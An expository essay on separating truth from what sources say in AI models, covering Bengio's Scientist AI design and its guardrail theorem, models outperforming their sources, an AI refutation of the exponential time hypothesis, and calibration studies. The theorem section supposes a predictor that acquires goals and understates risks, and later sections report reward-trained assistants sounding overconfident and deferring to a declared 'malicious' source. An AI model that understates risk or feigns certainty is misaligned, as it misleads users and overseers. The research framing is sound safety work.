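The most ambitious plan for separating true statements from reliable sources is the Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Before training, software would convert all the data into two kinds of record. A factual observation states something about the world directly, and the software may use this form only for measurements, the outputs of programs that have run, and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something at a given place and date.

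For example, the data would record the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards as something the society's website stated in 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false even though it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. If someone flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary text predictor would learn to repeat them, whereas a model trained on communication acts should learn more about the people who make such claims.

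Most subjects outside mathematics and science would have few factual observations, so the model might never learn to use the factual form for them. The design therefore treats the truth of every claim as a hidden variable. For every record that someone wrote X, a second component, the explainer, must include "X is true" among the possible causes of the record. The predictor must then assign "X is true" a probability, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it helps explain the records.

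Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose that X starts at 0.5, and that each of several independent sources would write X with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. After one source has written X, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

and after a second source it gives 0.9. (If the second source had merely copied the first, the probability would have stayed at 0.75.) Now add a measurement whose result was 99 times as likely if X is false. The probability of X falls to 1/12, or about 0.08. The probability that a third source, who has not seen the measurement, will write X is

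1/12 × 0.9 + 11/12 × 0.3 = 0.35

It remains certain throughout that two sources wrote X. The system therefore has a truth estimate of 0.08 and a source prediction of 0.35 for the same statement, and a user can ask for either.

In the elliptic-curve seeds case, Solinas's recollection and the specialists' endorsements of it would be communication acts, and the program run that reproduced the seeds would be a factual observation. Before that run, however, the system might have believed the specialists, as everyone else did.

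### What training aims at and what it assumes

The predictor, Q, takes a question y and a context x and returns a probability. The target of its training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from starting with a prior P₀ and conditioning on the whole set of n records, Dₙ:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The prior covers possible causal models of the world, and might favour those with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues allow any loss that is 0 when Q equals Pₙ on every question and positive otherwise. They also forbid any part of training from rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Training would start from random parameters, not from an existing language model.

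A next-token predictor is trained to match the frequencies of text, whereas the target here is a posterior, a set of credences about the world. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, and the paper gives no finished method for converting data into the two forms. Even a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would be only as good as its data and prior. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because no goal distorts it, but they acknowledge that it can be mistaken.

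The approach depends on whether the variable labeled "X is true" comes to represent whether X is actually true. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will, because a variable with some other meaning would be a less simple explanation of what people in different places and languages write.

The weak point is that a shared belief can also explain what many people write. "Specialists trust Solinas's memory" explains the specialists' statements about the seeds at least as well as any fact about the seeds does. The two explanations can't be told apart until some record depends on the fact and not on the belief. Krestnikov's experiments give reason for caution, since those networks learned a coherent false rule as easily as the truth. Krestnikov also ran two experiments to test whether economy of description had favoured correct answers, and neither supported that explanation. Those networks were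 ordinary text predictors without separate forms for facts, so the results do not refute the assumption, but they are a reason to test it.

When asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio (2025) answered in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. He had arguments that it should not, but he couldn't rule it out, and he suggested checking whether the variables meant what an ordinary language model would take them to mean. That check would catch a variable whose meaning had changed completely. It seems less likely to catch one that had come to mean "what informed people accept", since an ordinary model may well interpret the words the same way.

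### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem concerns dangerous predictors. A guardrail would withhold any answer that the predictor itself expects to raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A predictor is dangerous if, despite this guardrail, releasing its answers over a whole period of use would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The definition reflects the worry that a network might pick up goals during training and understate risks in ways that serve those goals.

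To state the theorem, sort all possible predictors into bands with similar losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's parameters are still random. Let C be a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C times what it was at the start, and so at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R. If R were one in a million and C were 50, the probability would be at most one in 20,000.

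The theorem assumes that a finite C exists, and it is reassuring only if C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because a serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such a harm. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale. It is so small almost entirely because the errors are assumed to be independent, but one misconception about mental health could produce thousands of them together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. They admit that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

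The proof does not depend on the difference between "X is true" and "someone wrote X". The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's probabilities rather than by what would really happen, so a predictor does not count as dangerous merely for repeating the posterior's mistake. Someone could therefore accept the theorem and still doubt that the factual form tracks truth.

A more relevant result in the paper is that if the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask, it will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. Bengio concludes that such a system might withhold some of its knowledge, but that users could trust its confident answers. This holds for statements that follow from the data, which excludes stories supported only by testimony, like the one about the seeds.

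### What the separate form would add

Suppose that a trained Scientist AI receives three questions about a statement X that the best writers accept: whether X is true, whether an ideal source would assert it, and whether the best actual source would. If X does not concern sources or what people know, a deflationist should expect the following answers from a coherent system:

| Situation | X is true | An ideal source would assert X | The best actual source would assert X |
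|---|---|---|---|
| The best writers are right, and the evidence supports them | High | High | High |
| The best writers are wrong, and other records show it | Low | Low | High |
| The best writers are wrong, and no other record bears on X | High | High | High |

The columns for truth and for the ideal source are the same, so on this view a coherent system could supply everything the separate form adds if it were asked about an ideal source. The separate form improves on a question about the best actual source only when other records show that source's mistake.

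The deflationist's prediction applies to coherent systems, and a trained network may not be coherent. The network has no records of an ideal source to learn from, so when it has to predict one, it might instead predict the closest source in its training data, a very good scientist, and give the scientist's mistaken answer. The factual form would avoid that problem because it mentions no speaker. Its benefit would then be practical, since users could ask for the truth estimate without depending on how the network represents an ideal person.

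An experiment could tell these possibilities apart using 1,000 invented compounds whose boiling points the experimenter chooses. The best source would report 950 correctly and 50 incorrectly. For 25 of those 50, the training data would also include observations that imply the right value without stating it, such as whether a sample was still liquid at a certain temperature. One network would train on records in the two forms, and another on the same information as ordinary text. The experimenter would then ask both networks all three questions about those 25 compounds. Unlike the four-token texts, these data would contain evidence of the facts that is independent of the best source's reports, so the truth and those reports could lead a network to different answers.

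No published experiment seems to have made this comparison. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* reports no experiments but recommends some, including tests with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they use the factual form. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. In July LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components.

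In the experiment with invented compounds, the most awkward result for the deflationary argument would be a network that gave the right boiling points when asked for them directly, but repeated the best source's errors when asked what an ideal source would say. The proof that the two answers must agree would still be valid, but the network would not satisfy its premises, and a user who relied on the proof and asked about an ideal source would get the wrong boiling points.

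## Models that know more than every one of their sources

A network that corrected the best source's boiling points would be more accurate about them than any writer in its training data. A deflationist can reply that the argument already includes an exception for such cases. If these cases are confined to a few questions at the edge of science, users can ignore the difference between truth and the best source nearly everywhere else. But a model can also surpass every writer without making a discovery, by learning from all of them.

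### Pooling separate reports

Suppose that a car left the scene of an accident and was equally likely to be blue or green. Three witnesses saw it separately, in light that lets each of them name the right colour 70% of the time. All three say it was blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

0.5 × 0.7³ / (0.5 × 0.7³ + 0.5 × 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

Each witness has only her own glimpse to go on, so each should have a credence of 0.7. A model that has read all three statements should be at 0.93, and should give the same probability to an ideal source's saying "blue". Its prediction for a fourth witness of the same kind is much lower:

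0.93 × 0.7 + 0.07 × 0.3 ≈ 0.67

The model's truth estimate therefore differs from the credence of every person who wrote a statement, although all three agree.

If two witnesses say blue and one says green, two of the reports cancel out and the model's probability for blue is only 0.7. All three witnesses agree just 37% of the time, so the majority is right in 78% of all cases, compared with 70% for a single witness.

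The model's estimate should also depend on where the reports came from. If it assigns a 50% probability to two of the witnesses having merely repeated what the third told them, three matching statements should raise its estimate only to 0.76. The specialists who endorsed the story about the elliptic-curve seeds were in effect repeating one witness, Jerry Solinas.

People can do this kind of pooling too. An insurance investigator who interviewed all three witnesses could write a report with a credence of 0.93, and would then be the best actual source. Review articles and encyclopedias pool evidence on many questions in medicine and history, so the deflationist's premise about the best actual source is more likely to hold there. But no one does this for most questions, and on those a model may be the first to read all the evidence.

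### Averaging out errors

Abreu and colleagues measured how far a model can outperform its sources in an invented world. They kept the structure of a network of real facts but gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs of simple sentences in which simulated experts stated their beliefs. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform the experts: averaging out their errors, choosing the right specialist, and combining facts known to different experts.

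In the experiment on averaging, each expert was right about a fixed share of the facts. In each of the other facts, the researchers replaced one name with another of the same type, such as one country with another, choosing separately for each expert. When 100 experts were each right about 20% of the facts, the model's top answer was right more than 80% of the time.

That figure depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each answer with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest answers, and at 0 the program always picks the top one. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

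A rough calculation shows why. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right name, and the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong ones. If there are 100 wrong names to choose from, an expert gives the right name with probability 0.2 and any particular wrong name with probability 0.008. Each extra expert who gives a name therefore multiplies the odds in its favour by 25. A name with 20 votes is practically certain to be right if the runner-up has three.

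The network nevertheless gives that name a probability of only about 0.2. This is an accurate source prediction, because a randomly chosen expert has about a 0.2 chance of writing that name. The estimated probability that the name is correct should be at least four times as high. A user who mistook the source prediction for a truth estimate would reject an answer that is very probably right.

The improvement comes from a rule for picking answers, applied from outside the network, so the experiment does not show that the network itself contains the higher number. The rule works because the experts' errors were scattered across different answers. If they had answered yes-or-no questions with 20% accuracy, all the wrong answers to a question would have been the same, and the top choice would nearly always have been wrong.

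### Where the idea comes from

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the phenomenon its name and tested it on chess. They first proved that a perfect imitator cannot beat its best source if one samples from it at temperature 1. Suppose that k experts are equally likely to answer each question and that expert i has an average score of aᵢ. The imitator's answers are a random mixture of theirs, so its average score is

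(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) / k

which can't be higher than the best expert's score. Lowering the temperature removes this limit, because the program then takes the answer that has the most support among the experts and ignores the rest.

The researchers trained networks to predict the next move in records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The researchers then rated each network by having it play 300 games against a chess program. At a temperature close to 0, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. A player rated 500 above an opponent is normally expected to take roughly 95% of the points in a match.

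Weak players often play sensibly until they make one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways. The results fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the first network's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

The third network did not outperform its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just a matter of random slips. The stronger players' moves were also less varied in the positions that came up often enough to compare. If this suggestion is right, averaging helps least when the sources are good, because their remaining mistakes come from things they all fail to understand. The researchers say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

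### Choosing specialists and combining facts

Voting does not correct errors that many people share. Suppose 90 laypeople believe the same myth about a drug and 10 pharmacologists know it is false. The myth wins a majority vote. But if each layperson writes one passage about the drug and each pharmacologist writes 20, the training text contains 90 incorrect passages and 200 correct ones, and the model's top answer is right.

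Abreu and colleagues prove that for a model to know more than both of two experts, the expert who writes more about a question must, on average over the questions, also be the one who is better at it. In their experiment, they divided invented facts into 5,000 areas and had simulated experts write mostly about the areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's answers were almost all correct, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. But the experts' errors seem to have been drawn separately, so the experiment is weaker evidence about myths that everybody shares.

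A model that chooses well among specialists knows more than any one person, but somebody has already written down each answer it gives. The deflationist can accept this by naming a different best source for each question. A model that combines facts is harder for the deflationist to explain. If one expert writes where a man was born and another writes who governs that town, the model can say who governs the man's birthplace. That answer follows from the training text, although no writer gave it.

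So many facts could be combined in this way that a model with a large memory is bound to answer many small questions better than any of its writers. Most of these questions are uninteresting, and a person with a library could answer any of them. The exception in the deflationary argument is therefore rare only if it requires knowledge that people could not have reached.

### The exponential time hypothesis

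Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out discovery. In October 2026, OpenAI's model made a discovery on a question computer scientists had been working on since 1999.

The question concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once. Each condition involves up to three yes-or-no variables, as in "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and some methods take fewer steps than trying them all. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some number c greater than 0, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest lists.

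Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces a table in which the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave ETH a probability of 70%. He gave only 25% to a stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerns conditions with more variables. Seto points out that these are one person's subjective estimates. Williams also gave a 20% chance that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. Lance Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity (2018), thought that figure was nearly 20% too high.

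These opinions rested on evidence that is unusual in mathematics. Boaz Barak argued in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012) that researchers with no proof either way should not simply declare themselves agnostic, because there can be too much scepticism in science. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) prints a two-year-old draft on similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms. The draft's first reason for believing them is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. Such failures are some evidence, but researchers with the same training may all miss the same idea, so a thousand failed attempts are much weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

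ETH is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof, which gives a method for 3-SAT that needs about 2ᴱ steps, where E grows no faster than a constant times

n × log log n / √(log n)

A further factor in the running time grows too slowly to matter. This refutes the hypothesis because E divided by n keeps falling towards 0 as n grows, so it eventually drops below any c that a defender of ETH could propose. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, it is 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶ and 0.0625 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. The stronger hypothesis implies ETH, so it is false too. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a separate paper whose result an internal Claude model had discovered, came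 a day after OpenAI's announcement.

Williams leaned the right way on the stronger hypothesis but the wrong way on ETH. Williams's 70% for ETH was not necessarily a bad estimate, since three in ten statements that a calibrated person rates at 70% are false. But a model that had predicted Williams's opinion perfectly in early 2026 would have called ETH probably true, and no human writing would have supplied the refutation.

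Much of what experts published about ETH still holds. They mostly wrote conditional statements, such as "If ETH is true, then this other problem is also hard", and a refutation removes the reason for proving those statements but does not make them false. Their practical expectations also still hold. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Whether the best actual source was wrong therefore depends on which of its statements is being checked.

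ETH, like the story about the seeds, is a poor fit for Collin Burns's plan to test models on questions that leave people undecided, because the only published number favored the false answer. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a claim about many-sided shapes that OpenAI disproved the following month, is a better fit. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers had expected the conjecture to be true, others had expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way.

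### How long a model stays ahead

Results like these are still exceptions among the problems that AI systems attempt. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that these were fewer than 10% of the problems given to the model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that there were about 4,000 problems. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of everything attempted, and had withdrawn three proofs by the time they wrote.

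A low success rate can still produce many cases in which a model is ahead of experts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a result costs between $100 and $1,000 on average, so the number of such cases depends partly on how much people are willing to spend. These were also famous problems that people had already tried hard to solve, so a model may well be ahead more often on questions that no expert has had a reason to examine.

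A model's lead over people can be short. Two days after OpenAI announced the refutation of ETH, Fortnow pointed to simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. People could evidently understand the proof once they had it, but nobody can say whether they would have found it by themselves. The deflationist's exception therefore clearly covers ETH only if it includes every question that no writer had actually settled.

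After the proof is published, the best actual source is a writer who has read it. Only a model trained on the new papers can learn the right answer by predicting that writer. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on the date of the training text as well as on the question.

### Consequences that nobody has worked out

The refutation of ETH also raises a difficulty for the proofs that the two estimates are equal. The ordinary axioms of mathematics and the definitions that every complexity theorist already knew imply that ETH is false, so refuting it required no new observations.

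Probability theory requires that anything that follows from a certainty also be certain. A coherent reasoner who was certain of the axioms and definitions would have had a credence of 0 in ETH in 1999. Williams's 70% breaks this rule, as would any figure above 0. Philosophers call a reasoner who satisfies the rule logically omniscient, which no person or machine is.

By this standard, OpenAI's model had the same information as the theorists but had reasoned further from it. As far as the mathematics was concerned, the theorists met the requirement that an expert have all the information the model has, yet the model's credence still differed from theirs. The deflationist's exception for models that know more must therefore cover extra reasoning as well as extra facts.

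There is no agreed way to extend the proofs to reasoners with limited computing power. *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* proposes a theory of "computational knowledge", which would describe what these reasoners can infer even if their beliefs are incorrect or incomplete. The proof about a better-informed expert adds up everything her information might turn out to be. This causes a difficulty when she is about to finish a calculation, because only one result is logically possible. A model that can't determine which one has to spread its probability over impossible results too. Balancing these probabilities as it would with ordinary evidence may still be sensible, but the proof no longer requires it.

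A model can assign the same probability to a claim and to an ideal source endorsing it, even if the model doesn't know whether the claim is true. Take the claim that 7,919 × 6,841 = 54,173,879. A model that hasn't done the multiplication might give it a credence of 0.6. It can also give a credence of 0.6 to an ideal source endorsing the claim, because it only needs to recognize that an ideal source would endorse the claim if and only if it is true.

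A model's estimate of truth can differ from its prediction of a perfect mathematician's answer if it puts more effort into one than the other. Suppose the model makes a quick guess of 0.6 when asked directly, but writes out the multiplication when asked what a perfect mathematician would answer. It will then find that the claim is true and give a probability close to 1. The two answers differ because the model didn't use the result of the multiplication in its direct answer, not because it had any reason to think a perfect mathematician might be wrong.

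A model can know what actual experts would say without being able to work out the answer itself, and the reverse is also possible. A model that had memorised Williams's table could have reported the 70% without considering any algorithm for 3-SAT. A model may also multiply two large numbers correctly without being able to predict what a tired bookkeeper would write down. Similarly, a model could refute ETH without knowing what odds the theorists would have accepted.

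Experiments by Abreu and colleagues show how much unfinished reasoning can reduce a model's accuracy. To test whether a model could combine facts from different experts, they trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on single facts and on 80,000 examples that each combined two facts from one expert's area. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly. When a question required one fact from each of two experts, it was right only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

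It is hard to say whether this model knew the combined facts, because they followed from things it could recall, but it usually got them wrong unless it wrote out the steps. Asking such a model to answer as a careful expert might improve its answers just because careful experts show their working. To test whether a model distinguishes truth from an ideal source's opinion, a researcher would have to allow the same amount of written reasoning for both questions and check whether a conclusion reached under one carries over to the other.

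## Calibration and response to sources in trained models

To compare a model's estimate of truth with its prediction of an ideal source, a researcher needs a probability for each. Models usually answer in words, so the researcher first has to turn their answers into probabilities.

### Reading a credence from a model's answers

Hofweber and colleagues propose a method that uses only the probabilities a model gives to its possible replies. Ask the model "Is it the case that S?" Let a be the total probability of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and let d be the total for all the replies that disagree. Then

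credence in S = a / (a + d)

Counting only "yes" and "no" may be close enough in practice. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10, and evasive replies the other 0.60. Its credence is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75. Without the division it would be 0.30, which would suggest doubt even though the model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no".

The division assumes that evasive replies carry no information about S. For the expert who said yes after a positive test and nothing after a negative one, the formula would give her view a value of 1, although the right credence before the test was 0.7. The formula also assumes that the model says yes with a probability equal to its credence. If the model always gave the answer it thought more likely, every credence above 0.5 would look like certainty. Finally, the formula assumes that the model doesn't lie, which is why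 Hofweber and colleagues say that the formula measures only revealed belief.

The formula doesn't require a model's credences in S and in its negation to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues left this requirement out deliberately, because they regard coherence as a standard that a believer can fail to meet. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that at most 0.21% of the sets of probabilities it measured from language models were exactly coherent, though most needed only modest adjustments to become so. The deflationary argument should therefore lead us to expect a real model's estimate of truth to be similar, but not identical, to its prediction of an ideal expert.

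A researcher can also ask the model to state a probability. Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the single number they had inferred from a model's behaviour, especially in capable models. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves, for example by calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet on it at 2:1. Even so, their answers to different prompts sometimes reflected the same underlying number on different scales. So if a weak model gives 0.6 to one question and 0.7 to another, the difference may come from how the questions were worded.

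### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues asked open questions instead of yes-or-no questions and drew 50 answers to each at temperature 1. They grouped the answers by meaning, using a second language model where the wording varied, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, its confidence is 0.7.

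The questions came from four collections: school word problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA), and factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models found them hard (SimpleQA). The researchers ran more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested base models and assistants, and asked for a word or phrase, a sentence, or, in mathematics, an answer after step-by-step reasoning.

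Base models that answered immediately were well calibrated in nearly every experiment. The smallest were about as well calibrated as the largest, which fits the earlier point that a model can be calibrated without knowing much. The results for one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, on competition mathematics show how much the other conditions changed. The figures are calibration errors, which are roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

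| Form of answer | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Sentence | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.202 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.951 means that the assistant gave almost the same answer every time and was almost always wrong.

The researchers explain the base models' success with their theorem that confidence is calibrated exactly when no simple correction to it would reduce the loss. They assume that pre-training finds any such correction that is easy for the model to learn. But because a model writes one token at a time, making "Paris" a less likely answer overall requires adjusting the probabilities of the first token. To adjust them by the right amount, the model needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". This is easy for a trivia question, but in a long calculation the model can't predict its answer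 until it has done the work.

To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues added small components to five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained each component to predict, before the model answered a question, how the model's answers would be distributed, whether or not those answers were correct. The models were well calibrated where the components learned to predict this accurately and poorly calibrated where they did not, which was mostly when the models reasoned step by step.

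Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On the school problems, the most common of a model's 50 answers was almost always right but often made up much less than the whole sample. Likewise, when the 100 simulated experts were each right 20% of the time, the leading answer's share of the votes was far lower than its probability of being correct. Someone who has seen all 50 answers should therefore give the most common one a probability higher than its share.

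### What assistant training changes

The assistants were mostly overconfident. To find out which training stage caused this, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on preferences between answers. Only the preference-trained version was badly miscalibrated. Imitation training uses the same loss as pre-training, so it still rewards accurate probabilities, but preference training does not.

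*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found that base models were better calibrated than the assistants made from them. However, every stage of training made calibration worse in OLMo 2, whose developers published a copy of the model after each stage. The two teams measured confidence differently, which may explain the disagreement. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, and that average depends on the wording as well as the meaning.

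Some of the overconfidence may come from a change in how the model chooses its answers rather than in its credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in one answer and 0.3 in another. Pre-training rewards it for giving the answers in those proportions, but a reward for correct answers favours giving the first answer every time. All 50 samples would then agree, and the test would record a confidence of 1 even if the model's credence were still 0.7.

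That isn't the whole explanation, because assistants often give inaccurate probabilities even when asked to state them. When Tan and colleagues asked three assistants to state their confidence as a number, the calibration errors ranged from 0.15 to 0.48 across five sets of questions. Asking an assistant whether its own answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as its confidence, gave errors from 0.19 to 0.57. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one likely cause. The reward models that score answers during training often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct, which would teach an assistant to sound sure in any format.

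Tan and colleagues' remedy was to give the assistant's answer to its base model and use the base model's probabilities instead. For Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the error on trivia from 0.17 to 0.03, but on another collection, Natural Questions, only from 0.45 to 0.25. A base model's probabilities are therefore not reliable on every kind of question.

Training for correct answers doesn't have to ruin calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They found that the usual method makes models too confident in wrong answers, and argue that a single objective for accuracy and calibration pulls the model in conflicting directions. When they separated the two objectives, calibration improved greatly and the model stayed about as accurate. It also matters when confidence is measured.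 According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), the confidence of a model trained by reinforcement learning becomes informative only after the model has committed to one line of reasoning.

### Predicting an answer key

The base models' results support the deflationary argument, because their probabilities for how a text would continue were also good estimates of what was true. But the tests used text that was unusually favourable to this result. Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, so the model was in effect continuing an answer key. People who write answer keys try to get every answer right, and they don't leave out questions they are unsure about. A key is therefore close to an ideal source, and a coherent model's prediction of the key's answers should be close to its own estimate of what is true.

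The researchers also marked the answers against a key. Suppose a base model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.8 on each, and 80 of its answers match the key. The model would appear perfectly calibrated. If the key and the model were both wrong on five of those 80, only 75 answers would be right, but no test that relied on the key could detect this.

Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that they would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Their theory applies only when people's answers in the training text roughly match the answer key, which excludes questions that people tend to answer with a myth.

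A more demanding test would use questions whose accepted answers have changed since the model's training. A researcher could ask an older model about the seeds of the NIST curves or the exponential time hypothesis, then score its answers against both the old consensus and the new findings. The test would also need to include claims that held up when people re-examined them, because even a calibrated model would look overconfident if tested only on overturned claims. Ryan Williams's 70% for the exponential time hypothesis similarly looks worse in isolation.

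### Telling a model how reliable a source is

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* tests whether models give a source's word the right weight, using exam questions with four options. The prompt describes an independent predictor that is correct with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, then gives the predictor's answer. The models in the earlier experiment with source tags could learn from their training data which tag to trust, but here the only evidence of reliability is the description in the prompt.

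Bayes' rule determines how a model that accepts this description should respond. If the named option is right, the predictor had a probability r of naming it. If another option is right, that probability was (1 − r)/3. The odds of the named option should therefore change by a factor of

r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r / (1 − r)

When r is 25%, which is chance level, the factor is 1 and the prediction should make no difference. Below 25%, the prediction should count against the option it names. If r is 5%, for example, that option's probability should fall from 0.5 to about 0.14.

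The researchers tested two small reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, on 200 questions each. They ran each question at least 200 times with the prediction and at least 200 times without it, and counted how often the model chose the named option. The table gives the average change in the log-odds of that option, using natural logarithms:

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
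| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

The change should grow by 5.89 as the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Qwen chose the named option in 84% of its answers when the prompt said the predictor was right only 5% of the time, up from 49% without the prediction. Using the formula in reverse gives the accuracy that would justify each response. Qwen treated the stated 5% as about 81% and the stated 95% as about 95%, while Gemma treated them as about 60% and 69%. Because Qwen's response to the 95% predictor is almost exactly right, testing only that case would wrongly suggest that Qwen takes account of reliability.

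A source with a stated accuracy of 100% is ideal, so a coherent model that accepted this description would always choose the option the source named. Qwen did so 96% of the time and Gemma only 78%. The deflationary argument relies on the same reasoning when it says that a model certain that a source is ideal must give equal probabilities to the source asserting a claim and to the claim being true. Either the description did not make Gemma certain that the source was ideal, or Gemma's answers were not coherent.

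Doubt about the description could explain part of the pattern. A model that ignored the stated figure, and assumed that predictors mentioned in exam questions are usually right, would respond in much the same way to every figure. But the models did respond to what prompts said about sources. When a prompt reported that a professor thought the answer was not a particular option, the log-odds of that option fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. A suggestion from the user's dog raised the log-odds by 2.4 in Qwen and 2.1 in Gemma, while one from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised them by only 0.44 in both. On average, the models still moved towards the malicious source's answer, even though an attempt to mislead should count against that answer.

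The responses were closer to Bayes' rule in another respect. For a given source, the rule multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting probability, and it keeps the other options in the same proportions to one another. The models' average responses to a professor, a friend and a dog approximately did both, except where the starting probability was near 0 or 1. The models seem to combine what a source says with their own opinion in roughly the right way, but give the source the wrong weight.

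The hints may also have changed what the models said without changing what they estimated to be true. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated the suggestion as an instruction. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a small network for following hints from two sources, one informative and one worthless, and it started to follow the worthless source too. The researchers don't claim that the same happened to Qwen and Gemma, whose training they could not inspect. They tested only models with up to about four billion parameters, so larger models may take better account of a source's reliability.

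### Equal estimates that respond differently to evidence

Even if a model gives the same probability that a statement is true and that an ideal source would assert it, the two answers may express different beliefs. Someone who has no prior opinion about a coin's bias and has seen k heads in n tosses should assign probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss. This is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and after twenty heads in forty, but the next toss should change the first estimate far more than the second.

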